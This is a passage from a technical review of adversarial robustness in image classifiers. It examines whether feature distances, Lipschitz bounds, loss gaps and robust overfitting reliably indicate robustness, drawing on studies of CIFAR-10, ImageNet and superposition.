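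For ordinary networks, the known upper bounds are also loose. A common method multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100. Together the layers return every vector unchanged, so the true factor is 1 and the bound, though valid, is 100 times too high. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes a finer version that uses spectral norms to calculate a separate limit for the margin over each rival class.

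### Spectral regularisation of representations

A bound that is too loose to certify a network can still suggest how to train one. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) studies networks that learn their features before the final task is known. Users later replace the original head with a newly trained one, so a defence that depends on the original may be lost.

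They extended a 2017 result by Hein and Andriushchenko to separate the head from the feature extractor. If a change δ of length at most R turns the prediction from c to k, then

‖δ‖₂ ≥ [ m_k(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ ] · [ 1 / max_y ‖J(y)‖₂ ]

where y runs over all inputs within distance R of x. J is the Jacobian of the feature extractor, and ‖J(y)‖₂ is the largest factor by which the extractor stretches a small step away from y. The first bracket is the distance to the boundary in feature space. The second converts it into a distance in input space.

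The first bracket depends on a head that does not exist yet, so Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the stretching. Finding its maximum over a whole ball of inputs takes too much computation. They replaced it with the stretching at x itself, limited that by the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, and then replaced the product with a sum. The penalty that they added to the training loss is

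(γ/2) · Σ_l σ_max(W_l)²

where σ_max(W_l) is the spectral norm of layer l, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum leaves out the head.

A network can reduce this penalty without becoming more robust by shrinking all its features and enlarging the weights of its head, which leaves the product of the two brackets the same. In a toy task with four training points, the head's weights grew, but the boundary also moved away from the points, so the penalty did more than rescale the network. An older penalty that includes the head mostly shrank the head's weights and barely moved the boundary. This fits the formula, because dividing the head's weights by 10 divides both the margin and the weight difference by 10.

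Yang and colleagues measured robustness with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted label and searches for the smallest input change that alters it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their penalty increased the size of this change more than the older penalty did, and it still did so after they trained a new head. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two penalties did about equally well, and most of the gain came from images that had been close to a decision boundary. The improvement was small with Barlow Twins, a method that learns features without labels.

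The clearest result came from networks trained first on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but their robustness differed greatly. Using the penalty only during the ImageNet stage worked best, while adding a penalty during the CIFAR-10 stage usually made robustness worse.

These experiments suggest that less sensitive features make a model more robust, but they do not certify robustness. The Tangent Attack may not find the shortest change that alters a prediction, so the reported lengths are upper bounds on the true minimum. The experiments also do not compare the method with adversarial training, and the networks are small by 2026 standards.

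### Which way attacks move the features

The bound assumes the worst direction, so it matters how close real attacks come to that direction. PGD follows the slope of the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a linear head, the slope with respect to the features is

Σ_{k ≠ c} p_k · (w_k − w_c)

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Every term is a weight difference pointing from the correct class to a rival. If one rival is much more probable than the others, the slope points almost exactly towards it.

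However, the attacker can only move the features by changing pixels. For a small L2 step, the features move in proportion to J Jᵀ (w_k − w_c), where J is the Jacobian of the feature extractor, and this can point in a rather different direction from w_k − w_c. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether attacks actually move features along weight differences.

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) studied an ordinary seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.8% of clean images correctly and 3.91% under a PGD attack. They moved each input along its adversarial direction, and about the same distance in random directions. The adversarial moves shifted the features significantly further than the random ones did.

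They also took the dot product of each shift with the weight differences between classes. For the attack, they used the weight difference between the true class and the wrongly predicted class. For noise, they used whichever weight difference gave the largest value, which favours the noise. The dot products were still significantly higher for the attack. A dot product grows with both the length of the shift and its alignment, so the two results are not fully independent.

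They also moved in a straight line from each clean input to its adversarial version, and the scores of the two classes crossed 43% of the way along, on average. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed, so the feature distance at the end of the attack includes this extra movement and can be much larger than the distance to the decision boundary.

Roth and colleagues used the characteristic direction to detect attacks. They added random noise to an input and checked whether its scores drifted back towards another class. On a larger network, this test flagged 99.1% of PGD inputs and 0.2% of clean ones. When they designed an attack that took the added noise into account, detection fell to 71.4% and the share of clean inputs flagged rose to 4.5%. Attackers trying to evade such a test can therefore partly change how their inputs behave in feature space.

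*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Some earlier researchers had argued that clean and adversarial inputs differ so much that a network needs separate normalisation for each.

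Zhang and colleagues compared the means and standard deviations using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of values would have to move to match another. Their ResNet-18, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, had 94.0% accuracy on clean images. Random noise of size 16/255 lowered its accuracy to 86.6%, and adversarial changes of the same size lowered it to 0.00%. But the distance between clean and adversarial statistics was not significantly different from the distance between clean and noisy statistics.

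The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Roth and colleagues measured how far each input's features moved. Zhang and colleagues summarised each layer over many inputs, and movements in opposite directions can cancel in such a summary. In the earlier example, where an attack flips the sign of the first feature of all four inputs, the set of values stays the same, and so do its mean and standard deviation. The Wasserstein distance is therefore zero, although every prediction is wrong.

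The studies also used different networks, layers and attack sizes, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a small distance between layer statistics does not show that individual features have stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the earlier evidence for a large gap arose partly because the clean and adversarial statistics came from networks with different learned scales and offsets. When they used the same scale and offset for both, the gap shrank sharply. Feature distances likewise have to be measured by passing both inputs through exactly the same network.

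### The same features with a different robustness

Feature distance does not determine robustness, because two networks can have identical features at some layer without being equally robust. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) found this in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* using model stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another through a simple trainable layer.

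In their most telling experiment, the front and the back came from the same network:

1. Take a robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench and freeze all its weights.
2. Insert one affine layer, which multiplies the channels by a matrix and adds a constant, after one of the network's eight blocks.
3. Train only this layer, on clean pictures, to improve clean accuracy.
4. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy, using AutoAttack for the latter.

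The inserted layer could have preserved the original network by passing its input on unchanged. Instead, training improved clean accuracy at almost every position. Both robust networks tested lost their robustness when the layer was in the first half of the network. In the first two blocks, such a layer has only 4,160 parameters, in a network of about 11 million.

The layers before the inserted layer are frozen, so their features do not change. For each input, the worst-case feature distance at those layers is also unchanged, because it depends only on those layers and the threat model. Robust accuracy can therefore collapse while this distance stays the same.

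At an early layer, the rest of the network acts as a non-linear head, so the bound replaces ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ with the fastest rate at which a margin can change as the features move. The inserted layer can increase that rate in directions the original network largely ignored, and a shift that was once harmless can then change the prediction.

When Balogh and Jelasity instead trained the inserted layer on adversarial inputs, the network largely kept its robustness. So the damage came from training the layer for clean accuracy alone, not from adding a layer. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network whose clean and adversarial branches shared all weights except in the batch normalisation steps. With the adversarial branch's scale and offset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 46%, whether the means and standard deviations came from clean or adversarial inputs.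 With the clean branch's scale and offset, it was at most 0.10%. However, the normalisation steps occur throughout the network, so changing their scale and offset also changes the features at most layers.

Near the output, however, the network stayed robust when Balogh and Jelasity inserted an affine layer and trained that layer only for clean accuracy. It stayed robust even when the last blocks came from an ordinary, non-robust network. Distances at late layers are therefore more promising than distances at early ones, since the layers that follow are less able to undo the features' robustness.

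Balogh and Jelasity suggest clustering as a possible explanation. Near the output, both robust and ordinary networks gather the images of each class into a separate group. If adversarial inputs also stay within the right group, almost any layer that separates the groups on clean images will classify the adversarial inputs correctly. In support, they showed that the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network and a house-number recognition network are also interchangeable once an affine layer is fitted between them.

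The main experiments date from 2023 and used small networks and one dataset. But one clear case is enough to show that feature distance at an early layer does not determine robust accuracy.

### How small changes can add up

More recently, researchers have asked why such small changes to a picture can move its features so effectively towards a rival class. They start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept having its own direction in feature space. They call these concepts "features", but a feature distance compares whole activation vectors rather than single directions.

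If there are more concept directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one concept slightly activates others. This effect is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attackers could exploit interference.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how many small feature changes can add up to a large one. Suppose 100 directions each have a dot product of 0.1 with a target direction, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Each adds only 0.005 along the target direction, but together they add 0.5. If the activations had random signs, most of the effect would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.05. This would explain why an attack does so much more damage than noise of the same size.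 It would also mean that a prediction can change even when every separate concept changes only slightly.

In toy models with 100 concepts and 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a model more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from real networks is indirect, because they cannot control superposition there. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a combination of a few learned directions. The autoencoders reconstructed the features of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they interpret as a sign that the robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD inputs activated 351 directions on average, compared with 126 for clean inputs.

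*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) connects this account with the weights of the head. Its toy network compresses the input with a matrix W_e and then applies a linear head. The L2 attack that most efficiently moves the network from class c to class k is proportional to W_eᵀ (w_k − w_c), which contains the same weight difference as the margin bound. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it could make the class directions perpendicular, and the vulnerability nearly disappeared.

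Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, with a narrow layer before the head. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They used the head's weights to predict these side effects and compared the predictions with what the attacks did. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement.

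| Data | Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 |

The high correlation at width 2 is not very surprising, because an attack that moves towards the target class in two dimensions has few directions available, so its effects on the other classes are largely fixed. That network also had only 58.7% clean accuracy. At width 10, still far narrower than the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the head's weights explain little about the effects on the other classes.

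However, a network can use fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers that had no narrow layer, and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the number of dimensions that held most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is the only cause.

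The simplest version of the account says that superposition causes vulnerability, so adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction in December 2025 and found that it fails. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer, calculated the share p_i of the total activation that went to each learned direction i, and converted the shares into an effective number of concepts:

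F = exp( −Σ_i p_i log p_i )

Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. If four directions have equal shares in a layer with two neurons, F is 4 and the measure is 2.

Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by as much as 60% with ten. It tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrower ones. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. At a quarter of that width, it did not rise in the deep layers.

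This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, but both could be right. Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and according to Bereska and colleagues, a network of a given size tends to represent fewer concepts when its task is harder. The two groups also measured superposition differently, and both did so indirectly. F depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues report several patterns that they cannot explain.

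Their results count against the idea that less superposition always means more robustness. They leave open whether attacks exploit interference, because the amount of superposition does not determine which directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis noticed that some robust toy models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, and they suspect that the arrangement of the directions matters. Stevinson and colleagues make a similar point that two heads can compress the same number of classes into the same number of dimensions and still be vulnerable to quite different attacks.

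## Whether a narrowing loss gap signals robustness

The bounds in the previous section start from a small feature distance. The claim that a model is robust often starts a step earlier, from a loss gap that shrinks during training or from one model to the next. Several proven results connect loss gaps with features, but "loss gap" can mean at least three different things, and a result about one often doesn't apply to the others.

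### Three gaps, and a predictor that closes them all

Let L be a model's average loss on clean inputs, and A its average loss on adversarial versions of the same inputs. Measuring both on the training data and on the validation data gives four numbers, from which people form three gaps:

- clean generalisation gap = L_val − L_train
- robust generalisation gap = A_val − A_train
- adversarial loss gap = A − L, with both losses measured on the same set of inputs

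Suppose a network has a clean loss of 0.1 on the training data and 0.2 on the validation data, and an attack raises both to 8. The clean gap is 0.1 and the robust gap is zero, yet the attack does enormous damage, which only the adversarial loss gap of 7.8 on the validation data reflects. The three are related by

robust gap = clean gap + (A_val − L_val) − (A_train − L_train)

so the robust gap depends on how much more an attack hurts on new inputs than on training inputs. An attack that adds the same large amount to both losses leaves the two generalisation gaps equal.

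A narrowing gap between training loss and clean validation loss does not show that attacks do less damage, even when combined with a theorem about feature shifts and the robust gap. That conclusion is about the adversarial loss gap, which is easy to confuse with the first gap but has not been measured.

A network that ignores its input closes all three gaps at once. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the network computes the same features for every picture and gives every class a probability of 1/10. Its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, on every input, clean or adversarial, old or new. All the gaps are zero, and so is the worst-case feature distance. Its accuracy is 10%. (This is still better than the 0.0% that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores under attack, so its stability is worth something, just not much.)

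What a defender wants to keep low is the adversarial loss on new inputs, and this has three parts:

A_val = L_train + (L_val − L_train) + (A_val − L_val)

The last two terms are the clean gap and the adversarial loss gap. For the constant predictor, both are zero, and the training loss of 2.30 makes up the whole sum. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if a rise in training loss does not offset it.

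### Bounds that connect the gaps with features

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Robust Generalization with Shift Consistency Regularization*, come closest to a theorem that joins the clean gap to feature shifts. They assume that the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss never exceeds M, and that it is k-Lipschitz in the features (its Lipschitz constant is at most k). With n training inputs and K classes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

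robust gap ≤ clean gap + (k/n) Σ_j ‖s_j − s̄_j‖₂² + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here s_j is the shift that the attack causes in the features of training input j, and s̄_j is the average shift for input j's class over the whole distribution. Both gaps are absolute values. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.02 M.

The middle term measures how much the shifts within a class scatter around their average, not how long they are. Short shifts keep the term small, since vectors no longer than r can differ from their average by at most 2r, but long shifts also keep it small if they are nearly identical. In the earlier example with two features, an attack moved a horse from (4, 3) to (3, 4) and the network output "frog". If the attack moves every horse by that same vector, the scatter for horses is zero, but the network still labels each horse with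 those features a frog. It then fails on training and validation horses alike, so the robust gap stays narrow.

The square in the middle term is also odd. If the features shrink tenfold and the head scales up to compensate, k grows tenfold while the squared scatter falls a hundredfold, so the term falls to a tenth of its size even though no loss has changed. A Lipschitz condition would normally give the unsquared length, which avoids this problem, so it seems safer to rely on the general idea than on the exact form.

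As evidence, Zhang, Qian and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network from epoch 60 to epoch 190 of feature scattering, a form of adversarial training whose attack pushes the features of a batch away from the clean ones. They used accuracy instead of loss. The amount by which the robust accuracy gap exceeded the clean accuracy gap moved together with the scatter, under both PGD and another gradient attack. However, both attacks ran for only 20 steps. When PGD was extended from 20 steps to 100, the robust accuracy of the network they trained with a penalty on scatter fell from 76.45% to 67.79%, while that of a conventional adversarially trained network fell only from 44.90% to 44.80%. Twenty steps were clearly too few for this family of networks, so the measured gaps may also change under a stronger attack.

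A result from 2022 bounds a different gap. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a model that trains against one threat model S and then faces a larger one, T, which contains S. They define the variation of a feature extractor g as

V(g, T) = average over x of max ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖₂

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of x that T allows. The variation is at least the average worst-case feature distance and at most twice that. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz in the scores and the head is σ-Lipschitz in the features, then

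A_T − A_S ≤ ρ σ V(g, T)

The theorem bounds only A_T − A_S. Both losses are averages over the whole data distribution, so the difference between training and validation data doesn't affect this gap. This is easy to miss because the paper uses "generalization gap" for the sum of A_T − A_S and the ordinary gap between sample and population. If S allows no change to the input, A_S is the clean loss and the theorem bounds the gap between adversarial and clean loss.

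The trainer does not know T, so Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal assume that a fixed rule, which they call an expansion function, turns the variation under S into an upper limit on the variation under T for every extractor the method could learn. When S allows no change, no such rule exists unless the extractor is restricted, because the variation under S is zero for every network while the variation under T can be large. Clean inputs alone therefore put no limit on how far an attack can move the features, which makes it hard to infer feature stability from clean losses.

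Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study models that have to learn to resist new kinds of attack without forgetting old ones. Their bound doesn't require one threat model to contain the other. They state it for distances between score vectors, and add a version for features followed by a linear head with weight matrix W. If we let one of the two threat models allow no change, the feature version becomes

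adversarial loss gap ≤ M₁ · ‖W‖₂ · (average of d_max over n inputs) + M₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − ρ. ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of W, M₂ is the largest possible loss, and M₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the scores, which is √2 for cross-entropy. The n inputs have to be independent draws, so one should use test pictures and not the ones that shaped the network.

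In the horse example, the head's weight matrix is the identity, which has a spectral norm of 1. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 on the clean input and 1.31 after the attack, so the gap is 1.0. If this attack causes the worst-case shift of √2, the bound without its sampling term is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2, twice the actual gap. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten to compensate leaves the bound at 2.

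Two of the assumptions, that the loss is Lipschitz and that it has a maximum, are hard to satisfy together. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but has no general maximum, as Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues point out. Counting errors gives a loss with a maximum of 1, but that loss jumps at the class boundary, so it isn't Lipschitz. For one fixed network and pixel values between 0 and 1, cross-entropy does have a maximum, though it may be so large that the sampling term is useless.

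All three results are upper limits on a gap. They show that the gap is small if features move little or move in step. The claim depends on the converse, that features move little if the gap is small, which no upper limit on the gap can establish. In the earlier example, an attack moved the features by (0, 5), parallel to the class boundary, so the adversarial loss gap was zero even though the feature distance was 5.

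### A run in which gap and distance rise together

The reverse might hold in practice even if it does not follow from the mathematics. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured how the adversarial loss gap and the distance between scores change during training. They started with a Wide ResNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist L2 attacks of size 0.5. They then fine-tuned it for 25 epochs to also resist StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the picture instead of changing pixel values independently. One run had no penalty, one penalised the change in scores under random noise, and one penalised the change under attack.

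In all three runs, the loss gap between clean inputs and the worse of the two attacks rose and fell with the distance between clean and adversarial scores. Both were much lower in the runs with a penalty. This is the most direct support for a link between a loss gap and a distance, but it concerns the adversarial loss gap, and the distance is between scores, which are the head's outputs, rather than features. The researchers see the correlation in the plotted curves, and any two quantities that grow over 25 epochs will look correlated.

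The direction of the change is harder to reconcile with the claim. Both the gap and the distance grew during fine-tuning in every run, including those with a penalty. In the penalised runs, the adversarial loss fell throughout, and the gap grew only because the clean loss fell faster. Without a penalty, the clean loss fell and the adversarial loss rose. So the gap widened whether the network was getting better or worse at resisting attacks.

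Loss and accuracy can also disagree. The adversarial loss rose during the plotted run, but in separate runs of the same fine-tuning method without a penalty, accuracy against the worse of the two attacks was 48.13% with 10 epochs of training and 50.89% with 25. One possible reason is that the loss keeps growing on inputs that the network already gets wrong. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that input doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 and the accuracy stays the same. The accuracies also come from the best epoch of each run, so they don't show any later decline.

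### Wider gaps with higher robust accuracy

The clean gap is a poor indicator of robustness in the simplest comparison, between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 using the same architecture, WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They used the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 on adversarial perturbations.

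| Network | Test condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 100.0% | 94.9% | 5.1 |
| Ordinary | attacked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | clean | 100.0% | 87.6% | 12.4 |
| Adversarially trained | attacked | 98.2% | 44.2% | 54.0 |

The ordinary network has the narrower clean gap, and its robust gap is exactly zero because the attack succeeds on every picture in both sets. Ranking the two networks by either gap therefore puts the ordinary network first, even though it has no defence against the attack.

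The table gives gaps in accuracy, and Cianfarani and colleagues show losses only as curves, so the table cannot be used to compare loss gaps. It does show that a model can have a narrow accuracy gap and no robustness, and the constant predictor shows that the same is true of loss gaps.

The group also trained the same architecture at widths from 1 to 10, once normally and once adversarially at 8/255. The table shows four of these widths. The gaps are again differences in accuracy, but now between training and validation data.

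| Width | Ordinary network, clean gap | Robust network, clean gap | Robust network, attacked training accuracy | Robust network, attacked validation accuracy | Robust network, robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 50.9% | 42.9% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 66.9% | 44.0% | 22.9 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 93.4% | 45.4% | 48.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 98.9% | 48.9% | 50.0 |

Widening the ordinary networks narrowed the clean gap from 8.5 to 5.1 points but did not bring the robustness the claim predicts. Cianfarani and colleagues attacked these networks at widths 1, 5 and 10, and each scored 0% on the attack made for it.

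Widening the adversarially trained networks raised the robust gap from 8 to 50 points and robust accuracy on new pictures by 6 points. The narrowest network had a small gap mainly because it could not fit the adversarial training inputs either, a milder version of the constant predictor's failure. From width 6 upwards, the gap stayed between 50.0 and 51.1 points while robust accuracy rose from 45.7% to 48.9%.

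The network of width 10 scores 48.9% in this comparison and 44.2% in the previous table, with the same clean accuracy of 87.6%. The scores most likely differ because the attacks did, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence. The increase in the gap is far too large to be explained by a difference in the attack.

Gaps are also hard to compare between threat models. When the group trained and tested a network against Gabor noise, a striped texture that the attacker can adjust, the robust gap was 7.4 points and robust accuracy was 92.5%. The corresponding L-infinity network had a gap of 52.7 points and robust accuracy of 46.3%. The difference is due at least as much to Gabor noise being an easier attack as to the network being better.

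### Robust overfitting

Within a single run of adversarial training, a widening robust gap can be a warning sign. The network's accuracy on adversarial training inputs keeps improving, but at some point its accuracy on adversarial test inputs starts to fall. Rice and colleagues described this pattern, called robust overfitting, in 2020. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) reproduces a CIFAR-10 run that ends with almost no errors on adversarial training inputs but a 51.4% error rate on adversarial test inputs. In ordinary training, a network that makes almost no errors on clean training images has a clean test error of only about 4%.

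Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give figures for different stages. Their network, a variant of ResNet-18, trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 108 in the run that they describe in most detail. They also varied the L-infinity limit used in training:

| Training limit | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 | At the best epoch | At the last epoch | Drop from best to last |
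|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 |

Someone who kept the last network at 8/255 instead of the best one would lose 5.3 points. But the run with the smallest drop also has the lowest robust accuracy at every stage, so less overfitting does not by itself mark the more robust network. (The tests probably became harder along with the training limits, which would lower the scores.)

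The gap does not show when to stop training, either. If the adversarial training loss falls by 0.5 and the adversarial validation loss by 0.2, the gap widens by 0.3 although the network has become more robust. Further training starts to hurt robustness when the adversarial validation loss rises or robust accuracy falls. Computing the robust gap already requires attacking the validation data, so anyone who has done it can check both numbers directly.

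Cianfarani and colleagues looked for the layers in which the overfitting happens. After every epoch, they used CKA to compare each layer's features for clean images with the same layer's features at the end of training. The first two of the network's three blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs, but the features in later layers kept changing. From about epoch 30, the adversarial validation loss rose while the training loss still fell, and the late features moved away from their state at epoch 30 without yet resembling their final state. They conclude that the deeper layers overfit.

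This matters for feature distances because people usually measure them near the output, where the overfitting seems to occur. However, the experiment compares clean features between epochs, so it does not show that the distance between clean and adversarial features grew at the same time. The pattern was also specific to PGD training and disappeared with TRADES.

### Why the robust gap opens

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a loss of features that several classes share, such as wheels for "automobile" and "truck". To measure how much a network uses shared features, they multiply each feature of an adversarial input by the head's weight for the input's class to get the feature's contribution to that class's score. They then average these contributions over each class and compute the cosine similarity between every two classes. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the sum of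 the positive similarities rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training.

In their explanation, a wheel detector lowers the loss early in training because it rules out birds and frogs. But it also raises the score for "truck" on every picture of a car, where the training label gives "truck" a probability of zero. Once the loss is low, they argue, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels and more on details that only cars have. This improves results on the training pictures but worsens them on new ones. On one picture of a car, the best network's attention covered the whole car, including the wheels. The last network's attention covered only the roof, and an attack on that network succeeded.

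They support this with a linear model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Above a certain attack size, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, even though some weight on them would make the model more likely to classify an attacked input correctly. Softer labels, which leave some probability for related classes, raise the attack size at which this happens. In the real networks, training with soft labels from a teacher network preserved the shared features and largely prevented the decline. This result fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because soft labels also change other things about training.

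Tian looks at the attack instead of the network, with an experiment that separates the two:

1. Train a network adversarially and stop at some epoch.
2. Use PGD against this network to perturb all the training and test pictures.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed training pictures, in the ordinary way, until it makes no errors on them.
4. Measure its error on the perturbed test pictures.

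On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the new network's test error was 4.13%. It was 6.06% with perturbations from an untrained network, 11.38% with perturbations from a network after 80 epochs of adversarial training, and 24.89% after 200 epochs. The perturbed pictures became harder to learn from even though the limit on the perturbations stayed at 8/255. The new network's test error also tracked the adversarially trained network's robust gap.

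Tian attributes this to local dispersion, roughly how differently the attack perturbs nearby inputs. As training goes on, similar images receive increasingly different perturbations, so what a network learns from one helps less with the next. Tian later attributes part of this to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a full step in the opposite direction. The scatter term of Zhang, Qian and colleagues expresses a similar idea for features. In both accounts, the robust gap opens because attacks push similar inputs in different directions, which can happen without changing the average length of the push. A feature distance measures length, so it could miss the change that opens the gap.

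The cause is still in dispute. Tian points out that one earlier explanation is that the network fits training inputs with a large adversarial loss, while another is that it fits those with a small one. The proposed remedies reduce robust test error by only a few percentage points.

Using a single attack step during adversarial training saves computation, but robust accuracy can then quickly drop to nearly zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In one such run, the score that Wei and colleagues use for shared features fell to 2.1. A robust gap measured with the same single-step attack may show no sign of the failure, since the network has learned to resist that attack.

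### When overfitting does no harm

A model can fit its adversarial training inputs almost perfectly and still perform well on new ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear layer. In each artificial image, one patch contains a signal vector of length μ that depends on the class, and the other patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may move each patch by up to τ in L2 norm.

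If there are enough training pictures for the strength of the signal, τ is small enough compared with μ, and the network is large enough, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero. With high probability, the errors on new pictures then satisfy

clean test error ≤ exp( −C μ² / σ² )

robust test error ≤ exp( −C (μ − τ)² / σ² )

for some constant C. In effect, the attack shortens the signal from μ to μ − τ. If the clean bound is e^(−20), or two in a billion, an attack with half the length of the signal raises it to e^(−5), or 0.7%. Once τ reaches μ, no classifier of any kind can have a robust test error below 25%.

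With N training pictures and d values per patch, the requirement for small attacks is roughly that N · μ² / (σ² d) is not too small. Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2 to 22 training pictures and a wide range of signal strengths. They trained every network until its training loss fell below 0.01, and robust test accuracy was high only when the data met the requirement. They found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the pictures.

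In these experiments, the robust gap does indicate robustness because all the networks have nearly the same adversarial training loss. The gap therefore equals the adversarial validation loss minus a constant, so the two must rank the networks in the same order. Training performance varied much more among the Wide ResNets of different widths. Their attacked training accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 98.9%, and the network with the smallest robust gap was the least robust.

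The theorem does not explain why the large gaps on CIFAR-10 appear. It assumes that noise is independent of the signal and that classes differ in a single patch, whereas CIFAR-10 classes such as automobile and truck have much in common. The attacks in the main experiments were also small, with a length only 5% of the signal's.

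## Whether feature distances track robust accuracy across models and during training

A feature distance could help someone rank models or monitor training if it falls when robust accuracy rises, even if they can't prove anything from it about a single input. Loss gaps don't reliably fall this way, because adversarial training can widen them while making a network far more robust. Feature distances track robust accuracy better than loss gaps do when the models differ greatly, but the results are contradictory when the models are similar or when researchers follow one model through training.

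### Ordinary and robust networks, layer by layer

The clearest evidence that feature distances track robust accuracy comes from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Cianfarani and colleagues calculated the CKA between each layer's features for clean images and for their adversarial versions. They used WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. They trained the robust networks with 10-step PGD and generated the adversarial images for the comparison with 20-step PGD.

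In the ordinary networks, CKA stayed high in the early layers, for up to a third of the network on the two ImageNet subsets, then fell to near zero by the end. In the robust networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers, out of about 80 in the CIFAR-10 network, counting each convolution, activation, pooling and normalisation step as a layer. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0% and the robust one 44.2%, so CKA ranks them correctly over most of their depth.

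A CKA near zero means that the attack changed which pictures have similar features. This is striking because CKA can stay at 1 even when every prediction changes.

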